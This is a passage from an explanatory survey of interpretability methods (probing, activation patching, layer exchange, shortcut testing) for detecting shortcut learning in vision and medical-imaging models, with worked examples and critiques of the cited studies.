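Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, used probes to find where vision-language models go wrong on basic tasks. In these models, a projection converts the image encoder's output into a form that the language model can take in. The researchers fitted a linear probe after each of these three stages and compared its accuracy with that of the model's written answers. The table shows the results for the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023.

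| Task | Image encoder | Projection | Language model output | Written answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 96.8% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 90.2% | 6.6% |
| Dog breeds | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% | 6.6% |
| Bird species | 92.2% | 87.3% | 34.1% | 34.6% | 6.6% |
| Counting (1 to 4 objects) | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 25% |
| Position (left, right, above, below) | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 25% |

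For breeds and species, most of the loss happens in the language model. A bigger language model reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. In the largest version of LLaVA-NEXT, a related model, a probe identified 86.9% of the dogs after the projection and 51.3% at the output. Chandhok and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause, since only 0.17% of the examples used to train LLaVA's projection and language model together were about dog breeds. Other researchers have blamed the image encoder, and Gavrikov and colleagues cite evidence for a bottleneck in the encoder and for one in the language model.

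Information can also be present at the final stage but missing from the answer. In InstructBLIP, another model in the study, a probe on the language model's output identified 95.0% of the common objects, but the written answers were right only 70.0% of the time.

The row for position shows the opposite trend. The probe gets only 51.0%, while the language model gets 63.0%. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder fails to capture how objects are arranged, but this doesn't follow. The language model sees the image only through the projection, so whatever image information it uses must already be in the projection's output. The wording of the questions doesn't explain the difference, because a language model without the image scored 25.6%. A more likely cause is that the researchers averaged the representation over all patches before fitting the probe, which blurs the location of each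 object, whereas the language model receives the patches separately.

As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among the images and fitted the probes again. For LLaVA-NEXT, accuracy fell to about chance, at 4.7–6.1% on dog breeds and 22.5–25.4% on position. They cite Hewitt and Liang for this control, but theirs is weaker. In Hewitt and Liang's text experiment, the same words appear in training and testing, so a probe can score well by memorising their random tags. Shuffled image labels follow no rule that carries over to new images, so even a probe with unlimited memory would score at about chance. A closer equivalent would give each dog breed a random label and test the probe on new photographs of the same breeds. Hewitt and Liang also distinguish between randomising labels for each word and for each example. The weaker control does limited harm here because the probes are linear.

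### How training changes colour, shape and texture

Fitting the same probe before and after training shows what training changed. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) ran an early experiment of this kind in *What shapes feature representations?*, using two sets of artificial images in which they controlled every feature.

The Navon images, named after a psychologist who used similar ones in 1977, show a large letter made of small copies of another letter. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. There are 3,250 images, because each of the 26 large letters can be built from 25 other letters and shown in five positions. The Trifeature images show one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. Each combination has 100 versions, with the shape rotated and moved, which makes 100,000 images.

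The researchers trained AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, and ResNet-50 to classify one feature while the others varied independently. For Trifeature, the training images contained seven values of each feature. The networks then had to classify, for instance, the same colours on three shapes absent from the training images.

Probes could decode much about the images from AlexNet and ResNet-50 before either network was trained. Colour was the easiest Trifeature property to decode in both networks, followed by shape and then texture. Probes recovered colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. On the Navon images, they recovered both letters with over 60% accuracy from the same AlexNet layer and about 25% from ResNet-50, compared with 4.3% by chance. In AlexNet, accuracy fell in the later layers.

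Training strengthened the target feature, which probes recovered better than they had from the untrained network, unless they had already recovered it perfectly. Training partly suppressed the other features, which probes recovered less well than before but still better than chance. In a network trained to name colours, a probe for shape can therefore beat guessing even though training has weakened the information about shape. Someone who didn't compare it with the untrained network might conclude that it had learned about shape from training.

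Hermann and Lampinen then made two features predict the label equally well, so that a network could use either or both. One feature always became much more decodable than the other. Colour was more decodable than shape, and shape more than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. In some layers of AlexNet, the less decodable feature was even less decodable than before training, although it predicted every label.

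Other experiments used weaker correlations, in which one feature always determined the label and a second matched the label only some of the time. The second feature was generally no more decodable than before training, and often less. It became slightly more decodable only when it matched the label 90% of the time.

Texture came last, although ImageNet networks relied more on texture than shape to classify the conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues. The order may depend on the images, since the Trifeature textures were fine artificial patterns. Another difference is that Hermann and Lampinen's probes showed which feature was easier to recover, not which would determine the classification when features conflicted. Hermann and Lampinen cite earlier work by Hermann and Kornblith in which shape was more decodable than texture in the convolutional layers of an ImageNet network.

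They did measure reliance in a simpler task without images. The inputs were lists of 32 zeros and ones, containing an easy feature that a weighted sum can compute and a hard feature that a weighted sum can't. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. The network still relied more on the easy feature when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time. Probes could recover the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, but they could recover the easy feature even when it didn't predict the label.

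### Why some features take up more of the representation

In those experiments, two features competed to predict one label. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) removed the competition by giving a network a separate output for each feature. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The trained network computed both features perfectly on new inputs.

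The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last representation each feature accounts for. This reverses the direction of a probe, because the regression predicts the representation from the feature:

R² = 1 − E‖W f(x) − h(x)‖² / E‖h(x)‖²

Here f(x) is the value of the feature for input x, and h(x) is the representation after subtracting its average. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers. The easy feature sets the first to −3 or 3, and the hard feature sets the second to −1 or 1. Their variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature accounts for 90% of the total variance and the hard one for 10%, yet a linear probe can recover both without error.

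The gap was about as large in the trained network. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) later put the easy feature's share of the representation at over 50% and the hard feature's at around 5%. The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. It also arises partly because a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways, which spreads the feature over more of the representation. Rare features also took up less space than common ones of the same difficulty.

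In networks trained on images, the order in which features are learned is not a reliable guide to how much space they take up in the representation. When networks learned to name the colour, texture and shape of a single object, both ordinary convolutional networks and ResNets learned colour first. Colour took up the most space in the ordinary networks, but shape did in the ResNets. With three objects in each image and only two possible answers per question, colour and texture took up more space than shape in both kinds of network.

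These differences matter for methods that look for the largest patterns in a representation. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two principal components with the most variance, the network still computed the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four components. Neuhaus and colleagues also used principal components, ten per class, to search for harmful features, so their search could miss a shortcut that takes up little of the representation.

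The differences also affect new classifiers. The researchers trained classifiers on the frozen representation to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy feature. A developer who reuses a pretrained network may therefore get a classifier that relies on a shortcut, even if the network computes the task-relevant feature perfectly.

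### From decodable to used

The argument that a successful probe reveals a shortcut has several steps. For the chest drains, it goes like this:

1. A probe predicts the drain from the representation of new X-rays, and does better than its controls.
2. The representation therefore contains information about the drain.
3. A network represents only information that its task requires.
4. A network uses the information that its task requires.
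5. The model therefore relies on the drain.

The first step is a measurement. The second follows from it, though the information may be about something that accompanies drains rather than the drains themselves. The third step is false, and the fourth is reasonable for a network that performs its task well.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether representations encode a property that the task doesn't need. They used networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They trained others on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. In one type of network, probes identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed-tense training. Guessing would give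 50%.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on large amounts of text. With random initial vectors, the two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still nearly equal. In an artificial version of the task, the networks only had to check whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random, and probes could detect it with well above chance accuracy. Smaller networks retained less of this useless information.

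These results show that a network can represent a property that its task doesn't require, but they don't show that its answers would stay the same if the property changed. A network trained only on the past tense might still respond differently to a sentence in the present tense, and testing this would require an intervention.

The third step is necessary because a network does not necessarily use everything it represents. For example, the last representation in ResNet-50 has 2,048 numbers. If the final layer turns these into two scores by weighted sums, the choice between the two classes depends only on the difference between the scores, which is a single weighted sum. The representation can change in 2,047 other independent directions without affecting the choice, and a probe can use any of them.

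Models sometimes, but not always, use the properties that can be decoded from them. Belinkov describes one study in which properties that were easier to extract also tended to guide a model's predictions, and another in which removing a highly decodable property from a language model did not necessarily make it much worse. Decodability and use also did not match in the counting networks mentioned earlier.

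### What a probe can still establish

A successful probe with good controls shows that a simple classifier could use the property. This matters most when developers plan to train a new classifier on a frozen network. If the network's representation shows whether a drain is present, and drains predict the diagnosis in the new training data, the new classifier may well learn to rely on them. Researchers can also use probes to compare layers or networks, as long as they treat each representation the same way.

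Ravichander and colleagues point out that a failed probe can be more informative about reliance than a successful one. In a typical classifier, the score for a collapsed lung is a weighted sum of the values in the last representation. A linear probe for drains can use any weighted sum of those values, including that one. If the score were higher on average for X-rays with drains, the probe could use the same weights to achieve a lower penalty than guessing. So if no linear probe can do that, the average score must be the same with and without drains.

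Equal averages don't rule out reliance, however. If a drain raises the score by 2 points in men and lowers it by 2 in women, and both sexes are equally common, the average stays the same even though every patient's score changes. The argument also holds only for the last layer, and only if there are enough images to fit the probe well. An earlier layer may hold the property in a form that later layers can recover but a weighted sum can't. A more flexible probe helps to check for this. When Hermann and Lampinen gave their probes a hidden layer and more training data, the probes recovered the suppressed hard feature only slightly better, which suggests that little of it was left.

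No practical probe can rule out every hidden format. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. Such a system uses information at every step, but the encryption makes that information very hard to decode. They add that these calculations are generally too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason trained networks tend to use simpler formats.

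## Intervening inside the network

To test whether a network uses the information a probe detects, researchers change part of the network's representation, run the remaining layers, and check whether the prediction changes.

### Swapping tokens between two images

*Activation patching* replaces part of the network's representation of one image, the target, with the same part of its representation of another, the source. If the network's answer for the target moves towards its answer for the source, that part influences the answer.

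*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* applies this to a vision transformer that counts black shapes. The network represents each patch of the image as a token of 768 numbers. In each of its 12 layers, a step called attention lets every token take in information from the others. An extra token, called the CLS token, gathers information from the whole image, and the network computes its answer from this token alone.

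The researchers made 100 images for each count from 1 to 10. Each image contains squares that fill exactly one patch and rectangles that fill three, so every patch is either completely black or empty. After training, the network counted the shapes correctly in every test image.

Suppose the source image shows a square and a rectangle, and the target shows only the square. The test has four steps:

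1. Run the network on both images and save all the tokens at every layer. The network answers 2 for the source and 1 for the target.
2. Run the target again, but pause at a chosen layer.
3. Overwrite the token at position i with the source's token from the same layer and position: h_target,i ← h_source,i.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the scores for "2" and "1".

The researchers repeated this at each layer and in both directions. In the early layers, the answer depends on the tokens where the images differ. Copying the rectangle's tokens into the target changes the answer from 1 to 2, and copying empty patches over the rectangle changes it from 2 to 1. Swapping the CLS token has the same effects, but only in the final layers.

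In the middle layers, copying the square's token from the two-object image into the one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the square appears in both images. The opposite swap changed the answer from 2 to 1. By that depth, the square's token contained information about the rest of the image.

How accurately linear probes recovered the count from a token did not match how much swapping that token affected the answer. In the middle layers, where swapping the object tokens could change the answer, probes recovered the count from them poorly. In the final layers, probe accuracy on these tokens exceeded 90%, but swapping them no longer changed the answer. Probes also recovered the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping it had no effect until the final layers.

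The network's design explains part of this mismatch. The answer comes from the CLS token alone, so changing an object token after the last layer cannot affect the answer, whatever a probe finds in that token. In the experiment, object tokens lost their influence even earlier. In one test with four objects, a swap that worked in the seventh to ninth layers had no effect in the last three. Attention may move information from the object tokens to the CLS token in the middle layers and then stop. A count placed in the CLS token too early would not last, because attention would still be writing to that token. The researchers call this explanation preliminary.

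The same general pattern held in 20 pairs of images, but all the tests used one network and one artificial task. The probes also had only 750 training images for tokens of 768 numbers each, so their results may understate what the middle-layer object tokens contain.

### Removing a cue from its own location

*Inference Dynamics* uses a similar swap to study shortcuts. It tests how deep in a network one can still undo a cue's effect by changing the representation only where the cue appeared. The experiments use ResNet-50 and a vision transformer fine-tuned on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, whose images combine a bird or car with cues that usually match its class.

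For each image, the researchers made a matched image without the cue by putting the same bird or car on the opposite kind of background, or by removing the object beside the car. They compared the two images on the *logit* of the class the network had originally predicted, which is the raw score before the network turns its scores into probabilities. They kept only pairs in which removing the cue lowered this logit by at least 0.5, about half of those that had passed their quality checks.

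Next, they replaced the representation at the cue's locations with the one from the matched image, one layer at a time, and left all other locations as they were. Two measures describe the result at each layer:

locality = change at the cue's locations / change at all locations

withdrawability = (z_with − z_replaced) / (z_with − z_without)

The first formula measures the change at each location as the length of the difference between its representations for the two images, then adds up these lengths. In the second, z is the logit, computed separately for the image with the cue, the same image after the replacement, and the matched image without the cue.

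Suppose the logit is 8 with the cue, 5 without it, and 6 after the replacement. Withdrawability is then (8 − 6)/(8 − 5) ≈ 0.67, so the replacement at the cue's locations undoes about two thirds of the cue's effect. If the changes add up to 6 at those locations and 4 elsewhere, locality is 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6.

Now suppose that at a later layer the replacement lowers the logit only from 8 to 7.7, a withdrawability of 0.1. The network still uses the cue, because removing it from the image lowers the logit by 3. Replacing the whole layer would also lower the logit by 3, since the remaining layers would receive the same input as for the matched image. The cue's influence must therefore have spread to other locations. In the counting network, too, object tokens in late layers had no effect because the answer by then depended on the CLS token.

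The researchers call a cue *locked in* once withdrawability stays at or below 0.20 for three layers in a row. The table shows how often this happened and how far through the network it typically began. It also shows how often locality had already fallen to half its initial value, among pairs with both changes.

| Images | Network | Locality fell first | Cue locked in | Median start (share of depth) |
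|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 0.61 |
| Waterbirds | Transformer | 88.5% | 93.1% | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 0.66 |
| UrbanCars | Transformer | 82.9% | 89.4% | 0.62 |

In most pairs, then, the cue's trace spread first, and only later did its original location lose control of the answer.

For the transformer, some of this is again unavoidable, because the researchers never replaced the CLS token, so withdrawability has to be zero after the last layer. ResNet-50 has no such token. It averages its last representation over all locations and takes weighted sums, so withdrawability after the last layer is exactly the share of the cue's effect that comes from the cue's own locations. On Waterbirds, these include every location that is at least a quarter background, which is often most of the image. If the cue stays locked in to the end, at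 least 80% of the background's effect must pass through the few locations that the bird fills. This is possible because deep filters respond to a much wider area than their own location, but the result is surprising and should be replicated.

Several controls make it less likely that the editing itself caused the pattern. Neither swapping in another background of the same kind nor replacing random locations reproduced it. Replacing a larger region delayed the lock-in but did not prevent it. The researchers compared two ways of choosing the new background on 2,312 pairs. Images that locked in early with one method tended to do so with the other (rank correlation 0.79), although the starting point typically differed between methods by 11% of the network's depth.

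They also tested whether lock-in predicts where a correction works best. They trained a separate module to reconstruct the representation without the cue, and tried it at every layer. The best layer for this correction came before lock-in in 83–91% of cases, compared with roughly 60% for a randomly chosen layer. With the correction one layer before lock-in, the networks classified 94.1% of the images correctly, compared with 89.2% one layer after it.

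### Exchanging layers between networks

The swaps so far change what a finished network computes for one image. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) instead exchange trained layers to find out which parts of a network learn the shortcut and which stop using the task-relevant features.

One study divided each network into six blocks and trained versions of it on clean and skewed data. In one experiment, every CIFAR-10 photograph had a handwritten digit blended into its corner. The digit was random in the clean data, but in the skewed data it was made to match the class in 127 of every 128 images. The test images were clean, so any extra errors came from training on the skewed data.

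Tsoy and Konstantinov trained the networks side by side from the same starting weights. Joining blocks from two finished networks would be a poor test, because the blocks would not have adapted to each other. In one example, the first network trains entirely on clean images. After every step, the second network copies the first network's first five blocks and trains only its own last block, using skewed versions of the same images. The copied blocks never learn from the skew, but the last block can adapt to them as they develop.

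The table shows the results for ResNet-18, with the two middle error rates calculated from the published shares.

| First five blocks trained on | Last block trained on | Errors on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | Clean data | 4.3% |
| Clean data | Skewed data | about 4.3% |
| Skewed data | Clean data | about 9.3% |
| Skewed data | Skewed data | 25.3% |

Skewed training adds 21.0 points of error in total, and Tsoy and Konstantinov split this in two ways. The first asks what happens if the last block trains on skewed data either way:

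- **Encoding** is the extra error from having skewed instead of clean earlier blocks, which make the shortcut easy to use: 25.3 − 4.3 = 21.0 points.
- **Underuse** is the extra error when the last block trains on skewed data but the earlier blocks are clean. The last block could use the task-relevant features but may neglect them: 4.3 − 4.3 = 0 points.

The second way starts from the skewed earlier blocks:

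- **Forgetting** is the extra error that remains even when the last block trains on clean data, because the earlier blocks have lost some of the task-relevant features: 9.3 − 4.3 = 5.0 points.
- **Amplification** is the further error from training the last block on skewed data too: 25.3 − 9.3 = 16.0 points.

The shortcut thus did almost no harm unless the earlier blocks had also trained on it. Even then, training only the last block on clean data removed about three quarters of the extra error, so the earlier blocks had kept most of the information needed to recognise the objects. Park and colleagues found something similar with their probes, which had learned about the objects, though the texture overrode what they had learned.

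Tsoy and Konstantinov repeated the experiment with four kinds of network and two other image sets, Waterbirds and CelebA. In CelebA, a collection of faces, gender predicted hair colour. They attribute 67–88% of the forgetting under the same strong skew to the last block. "Forgetting" is misleading here, because the percentage is the share of the extra error that disappears when only the last block is trained on clean data. Those errors occur mostly because the network doesn't use features it has.

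Encoding happened in different layers depending on the image set and type of network, which together explained more than 80% of the variation. In a small transformer, the second and third blocks accounted for about 80% of the encoding of the corner digit. For CelebA, the fifth block accounted for 59–65% of the encoding in all four networks. A remedy aimed at one layer may therefore not work for another network or image set.

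No single block was responsible for the whole shortcut. When only one block of the ResNet-18 came from clean training and the other five trained on skewed data, the reductions in error for the six blocks added up to 144% of the gap, so different blocks could prevent some of the same errors. When only one block came from skewed training, the increases added up to 11%, because the other blocks could adapt to it.

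This method needs clean training data and many extra networks, so it can't test a finished model on its own. It also measures how a network learns a shortcut, not how much a given model relies on it for a given image.

### How a swap can mislead

Patching can put a network in a state that no image would produce. In the counting test, for example, it places a token from a two-object image among tokens from a one-object image. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can give a convincing but wrong result.

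Researchers built a tiny network that answers "A" if any of three internal units is active. Images of class A activate the first or second unit, and images of class B activate none. One intervention subtracts the average representation of B from that of A and adds the difference to the representation of a B image. For one kind of B image, the answer changes to "A" as expected, but only because the third unit becomes active, and no real image of either class can activate it. The result seems to confirm how the network recognises A, but the intervention changed the answer through a route that the network never normally uses.

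Grant and colleagues tested three common intervention methods on language models, and all three produced representations outside the natural range. Results from such interventions can still be right, since the network may ignore the unusual part. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the altered representations are from natural ones and repeating the test in different contexts, because a change that looks harmless in one context can change the network's answer in another. Using matched images, as *Inference Dynamics* does, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the representation at each location comes from a real image but the combination may not.

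A swap with no effect can also be misleading, because another part of the network may do the same job. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer in a language model, another layer's effect increased to compensate. Researchers must disable several parts together to detect such backups, just as they must suppress several image cues together.

A component can look like a backup without being one. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how four language models judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Of 81 other components that these neurons could influence, 52 opposed them in proportion to the strength of the neurons' signal, even without any intervention.

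Suppose a neuron adds 5 points to a score and such a counterweight takes away 2. Disabling the neuron also removes the counterweight's effect, so the score falls by only 3 points. That drop understates what the neuron itself contributes, but it is the right measure of reliance on a cue, because the counterweight is part of how the model normally responds. Both studies used language models, so they don't show how common either effect is in vision models.

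A swap can reliably change the answer without showing which feature is responsible. In another test of the counting network, the source image showed a rectangle and two squares, and the target showed only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's tokens from the source into the target changed the answer from 1 to 2 in two of the middle layers, but never to 3, as it should have if those tokens carried the full count. They may have carried something vaguer, such as the presence of other objects. A probe for the exact count would do poorly on such tokens even if a probe for the vaguer property would do well, so part of the mismatch between probes and patching may come from probing for the wrong property.

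The same problem affects natural cues. Replacing a lake with a forest changes colour, brightness and texture, and the network may respond to any of them. Swapping one lake for another is a useful control because it changes many details but not the type of background. Researchers can also swap less of the representation by using distributed alignment search, which learns the directions that carry a chosen property and swaps only those. It was one of the three methods that produced unnatural representations in the tests by Grant and colleagues, so these narrower swaps need the same checks.

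## Auxiliary regression targets

Many shortcut cues, such as a chest drain, are either present in an image or absent, but others, such as a patient's age, vary continuously. To study continuous cues, researchers use an *auxiliary regression target*, a continuous quantity that a model or probe learns to predict in addition to the main task.

The target may be a suspected shortcut. If a patient's age can be predicted from the representation of a network trained only to detect disease, the network may be using age in place of signs of disease. The target may also be a quantity relevant to the task, such as a count of objects, the area of cell nuclei in a tumour test or a robot's progress through its task, in which case researchers want to know whether the representation tracks it. In both cases, a good prediction shows that the quantity is decodable but doesn't show that the model uses it.

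### How accurate is an age probe?

The usual measure is the *mean absolute error* (MAE), the average distance between the predicted and true values:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|

If a probe predicts ages of 40, 50 and 60 for patients who are 30, 50 and 70, its absolute errors are 10, 0 and 10 years, so its mean absolute error (MAE) is 6.7 years.

An MAE means little without a baseline. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in the NIH chest X-rays. They then froze the networks and fitted linear probes to predict age. The probes were off by 11.9 years on average. If all the patients had been in their fifties, guessing 55 for everyone would have been more accurate.

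Brown and colleagues therefore estimated two bounds. The upper bound, 13.6 years, is the error from always guessing the mean age of the training patients. The lower bound, 6.4 years, is the error of a network of the same design trained from the start to predict age. The probe's error of 11.9 years was (13.6 − 11.9)/(13.6 − 6.4), or 24%, of the way from the upper bound to the lower. The disease networks held some information about age, but much less than the X-rays contain. The lower bound is only an estimate, since a better network might predict age more accurately.

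Other studies report R², which has the upper bound built in:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the mean of the true values. Guessing the mean gives 0, perfect predictions give 1, and predictions worse than guessing the mean give a negative score.

### Turning age information up and down

The method in the title, *shortcut testing*, varies how much age information a network holds and checks whether the fairness of its predictions changes as well. It has five steps:

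1. Build a network in which two "heads", one for the disease and one for age, share a single encoder. During training, the errors of each head produce corrections to the encoder, called gradients.
2. Multiply the age head's gradient by a chosen factor before it reaches the encoder. A positive factor makes the encoder hold more information about age. A factor of zero gives an ordinary disease model. A negative factor reverses the corrections, so the encoder changes in whatever way makes age harder to predict.
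3. Train five models, with different random starting points, for each of 25 factors between −0.1 and 0.1. This gives 125 models.
4. Freeze each encoder, fit a new linear probe for age, and record its MAE.
5. Measure how unfair each model's disease predictions are, and calculate the correlation between unfairness and the MAE.

Brown and colleagues measured unfairness by *separation*, which describes how a model's error rates change with age among patients with the same diagnosis. They fitted one logistic curve to the model's detection rate in patients with effusion and another to its false-alarm rate in patients without it. If b₁ and b₂ are the slopes of the two curves per year of age, then:

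s = (|b₁| + |b₂|)/2

A score of 0 means neither rate steadily rises or falls with age. Brown and colleagues convert s into a disparity per decade with the formula e^(10s) − 1, so s = 0.01 corresponds to 10.5% and s = 0.02 to 22.1%.

They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the order of the models. A high MAE means that a model's representation contains little information about age, so a negative correlation is the sign of a shortcut. It means that models whose representations contain less age information tend to make fairer predictions.

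To check the method, they also created two altered versions of the data. For the age-biased version, they preferentially removed older patients without effusion and younger patients with it. For the balanced version, they removed patients so that those with and without effusion had nearly the same ages. The AUC and separation in the table are for models without an age head.

| Training data | Mean age with / without effusion | AUC | Separation | Correlation between age error and separation |
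|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.3 / 48.2 | 0.882 | 0.011 | −0.224 (p = 0.016) |
| Age-biased | 55.8 / 44.6 | 0.901 | 0.040 | −0.668 (p < 0.001) |
| Balanced | 50.1 / 50.0 | 0.883 | 0.002 | 0.116 (p = 0.22) |

The correlation was strong in the data where the researchers had strengthened the link between age and disease, weak in the original data, and not significant where they had removed the link. Before calculating the correlation, they excluded models with an AUC below 0.8, because a model can look fair simply by detecting little. They call this threshold arbitrary.

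The age-biased models had the highest AUC only on data with the same bias, and their performance fell on the other two versions of the data. Reversing the age gradient roughly halved their separation but slightly lowered AUC. Balancing the training data worked better, with no loss of AUC.

### The same age information with different effects

The most informative comparison is between models with the same amount of age information but different training data. Brown and colleagues selected models with an age error between 8.5 and 9.5 years. Average separation was 0.0016 (a disparity of 1.6% per decade) for the 24 models trained on balanced data and 0.0384 (47% per decade) for the 43 trained on age-biased data.

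An age probe would have given these two groups about the same score. Age helped to predict effusion in the biased data but not in the balanced data, where using it would not have improved the disease head's predictions even when the age head had forced it into the representation. This is some of the clearest evidence from medical images that how well a property can be decoded is a poor guide to how much it affects a model's answers.

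The 47% comes from the slope of a logistic curve, so it describes a change in odds and is easy to misread. If a model detects 80% of cases at one age, the odds are 4 to 1. Raising them by 47% gives 5.9 to 1, a detection rate of about 85%. A gap of five points per decade is still serious, since it adds up over a lifetime.

A larger study seems at first to contradict this. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that the better they could decode age, race or sex from a model, the less fair it tended to be. For models that identify X-rays without any findings, how well age could be decoded had a correlation of 0.82 with the gap in error rates between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100.

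The two results are compatible, because Yang and colleagues calculated each correlation among models trained for the same task on the same dataset. Brown and colleagues also found that age information and unfairness rose together among models trained on the same biased data. The relationship does not hold across datasets, so nobody can judge a single model's fairness from its age probe. Yang and colleagues also varied general training settings instead of the age information, so those settings may have affected both age information and unfairness.

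### Race and acne

Brown and colleagues then tried the method on race, using Stanford X-rays and models that detect enlarged hearts. In these data, 19.8% of Black patients and 11.5% of White patients had the condition. Race information, measured by the AUC of a race probe, had a correlation of 0.469 with unfairness (p < 0.001). The correlation is positive because the AUC of a race probe rises with the amount of information, whereas the error of an age probe falls. Some models were fairer than the ordinary one and detected enlarged hearts just as well.

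In the acne case, by contrast, changing the amount of age information in a model that names skin conditions from photographs had no significant effect on separation (correlation −0.177, p = 0.07). An age shortcut had seemed likely because patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The probe predicted age with an error of 9.58 years, which covered 62% of the distance from guessing (13.29 years) to a dedicated model (7.32 years). The skin-condition model also missed more acne in older patients.

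Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut does not seem to cause the unfairness. Other causes are possible. For instance, acne may look different in older people, or the training data may contain too few older people with acne. However, −0.177 isn't far from the −0.224 that they counted as a shortcut in the original X-rays, and the two results fall on either side of the usual threshold of p = 0.05. The gradient factor was also less effective here, since a wide range of values left the age error almost unchanged. The result is weak evidence against a strong shortcut and can't rule out a modest one.

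The reported acne disparity of up to 53% per decade appears to be a fall (1 − e^(−0.755)), whereas the 47% reported for the biased X-rays appears to be a rise. The X-ray formula would give 113% for acne, so the acne model was far less fair than the models trained on the biased X-rays, even though the reported percentages look similar.

### What shortcut testing can miss

Brown and colleagues also ran the test on artificial data for which they knew what to expect. The task was to say whether a handwritten digit was below 5, and a small red or green square served as the cue. When colour was almost unrelated to the label, the test raised a false alarm in 3 of 50 trials, about the 5% expected by chance. When colour was strongly related to the label, it detected the shortcut in all 50. The test did well at both extremes, but these results don't show how often it would miss a moderate shortcut.

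The test evaluates a way of training rather than a particular model. All 125 networks are newly trained, and the one a hospital uses may not be among them. A hospital that buys a finished model without its training data can't run the test. Researchers also have to know which attribute to suspect and have it recorded for every patient.

A more basic limitation is that Brown and colleagues define an attribute's effect as a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. They chose this definition because age is partly legitimate evidence for many diseases, so some reliance on it may be reasonable. For a similar reason, *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* (2026) reduces age-related differences in error rates without forcing the model to ignore age.

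A model can rely on age without becoming less fair. Among networks trained on the original data to detect any abnormality, those with more age information tended to be fairer. Age may have helped them interpret the images, but a test that measures only harm to fairness would not count this as a shortcut. Separation can also miss unfairness that does not rise or fall steadily with age. If a model does worst on the youngest and oldest patients, the slopes may be close to zero. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, therefore advises choosing the fairness measure carefully. It also recommends checking that the gradient factor changes the amount of age information.

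A significant result doesn't show how strong a shortcut is, either, because even a tiny effect becomes significant if researchers train enough models. A fairer model also doesn't necessarily stay fair elsewhere. Yang and colleagues compared fairness at the training hospital with fairness on outside data for 16 combinations of task and attribute. In five, the models that were fairer at the training hospital tended to be less fair on outside data.

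### Regressing what pathologists look at

When the target is relevant to the task, researchers hope to find that the model uses it. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018) tested this in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, using a network that detects tumours in microscope images of lymph nodes. Pathologists grade breast cancer partly by the size, shape and texture of cell nuclei. The researchers measured these properties in 300 patches of breast tissue in which others had already outlined the nuclei.

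For each property, they fitted a linear regression from the network's representation Φ(x) to the measured value c:

c ≈ v · Φ(x)

The vector v, the *regression concept vector*, points in the direction in which the predicted value rises fastest. A small step along the vector for nuclear area should therefore make the representation look like that of an image with larger nuclei. To see whether the network responds, the researchers calculated how fast the tumour probability f changes along v:

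S = (∂f/∂Φ) · v

A positive S means that more of the property pushes the answer towards "tumour", and a negative S that it pushes the answer away. They calculated S for 300 new patches and combined the results into one score:

Br = R² × (mean of S / standard deviation of S)

The score is large only if the regression fits well and the network responds consistently. If R² is 0.6, the mean of S is 0.02 and its standard deviation is 0.04, then Br is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Finally, they divided all the scores by the largest one, so a score of 1 or −1 marks the strongest property in the comparison, not the strongest effect possible.

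Texture had the clearest effect. Contrast, which measures how much brightness varies between neighbouring pixels inside the nuclei, scored 0.25, and S was positive in about 75% of patches. Correlation between neighbouring pixels, another texture measure, scored −1, and S was positive in only about 10%. This fits the grading rules, in which unusually dark nuclei are a warning sign. The area of the nuclei also had a significant effect, but elongation and the Euler number, which reflects holes in a shape, did not.

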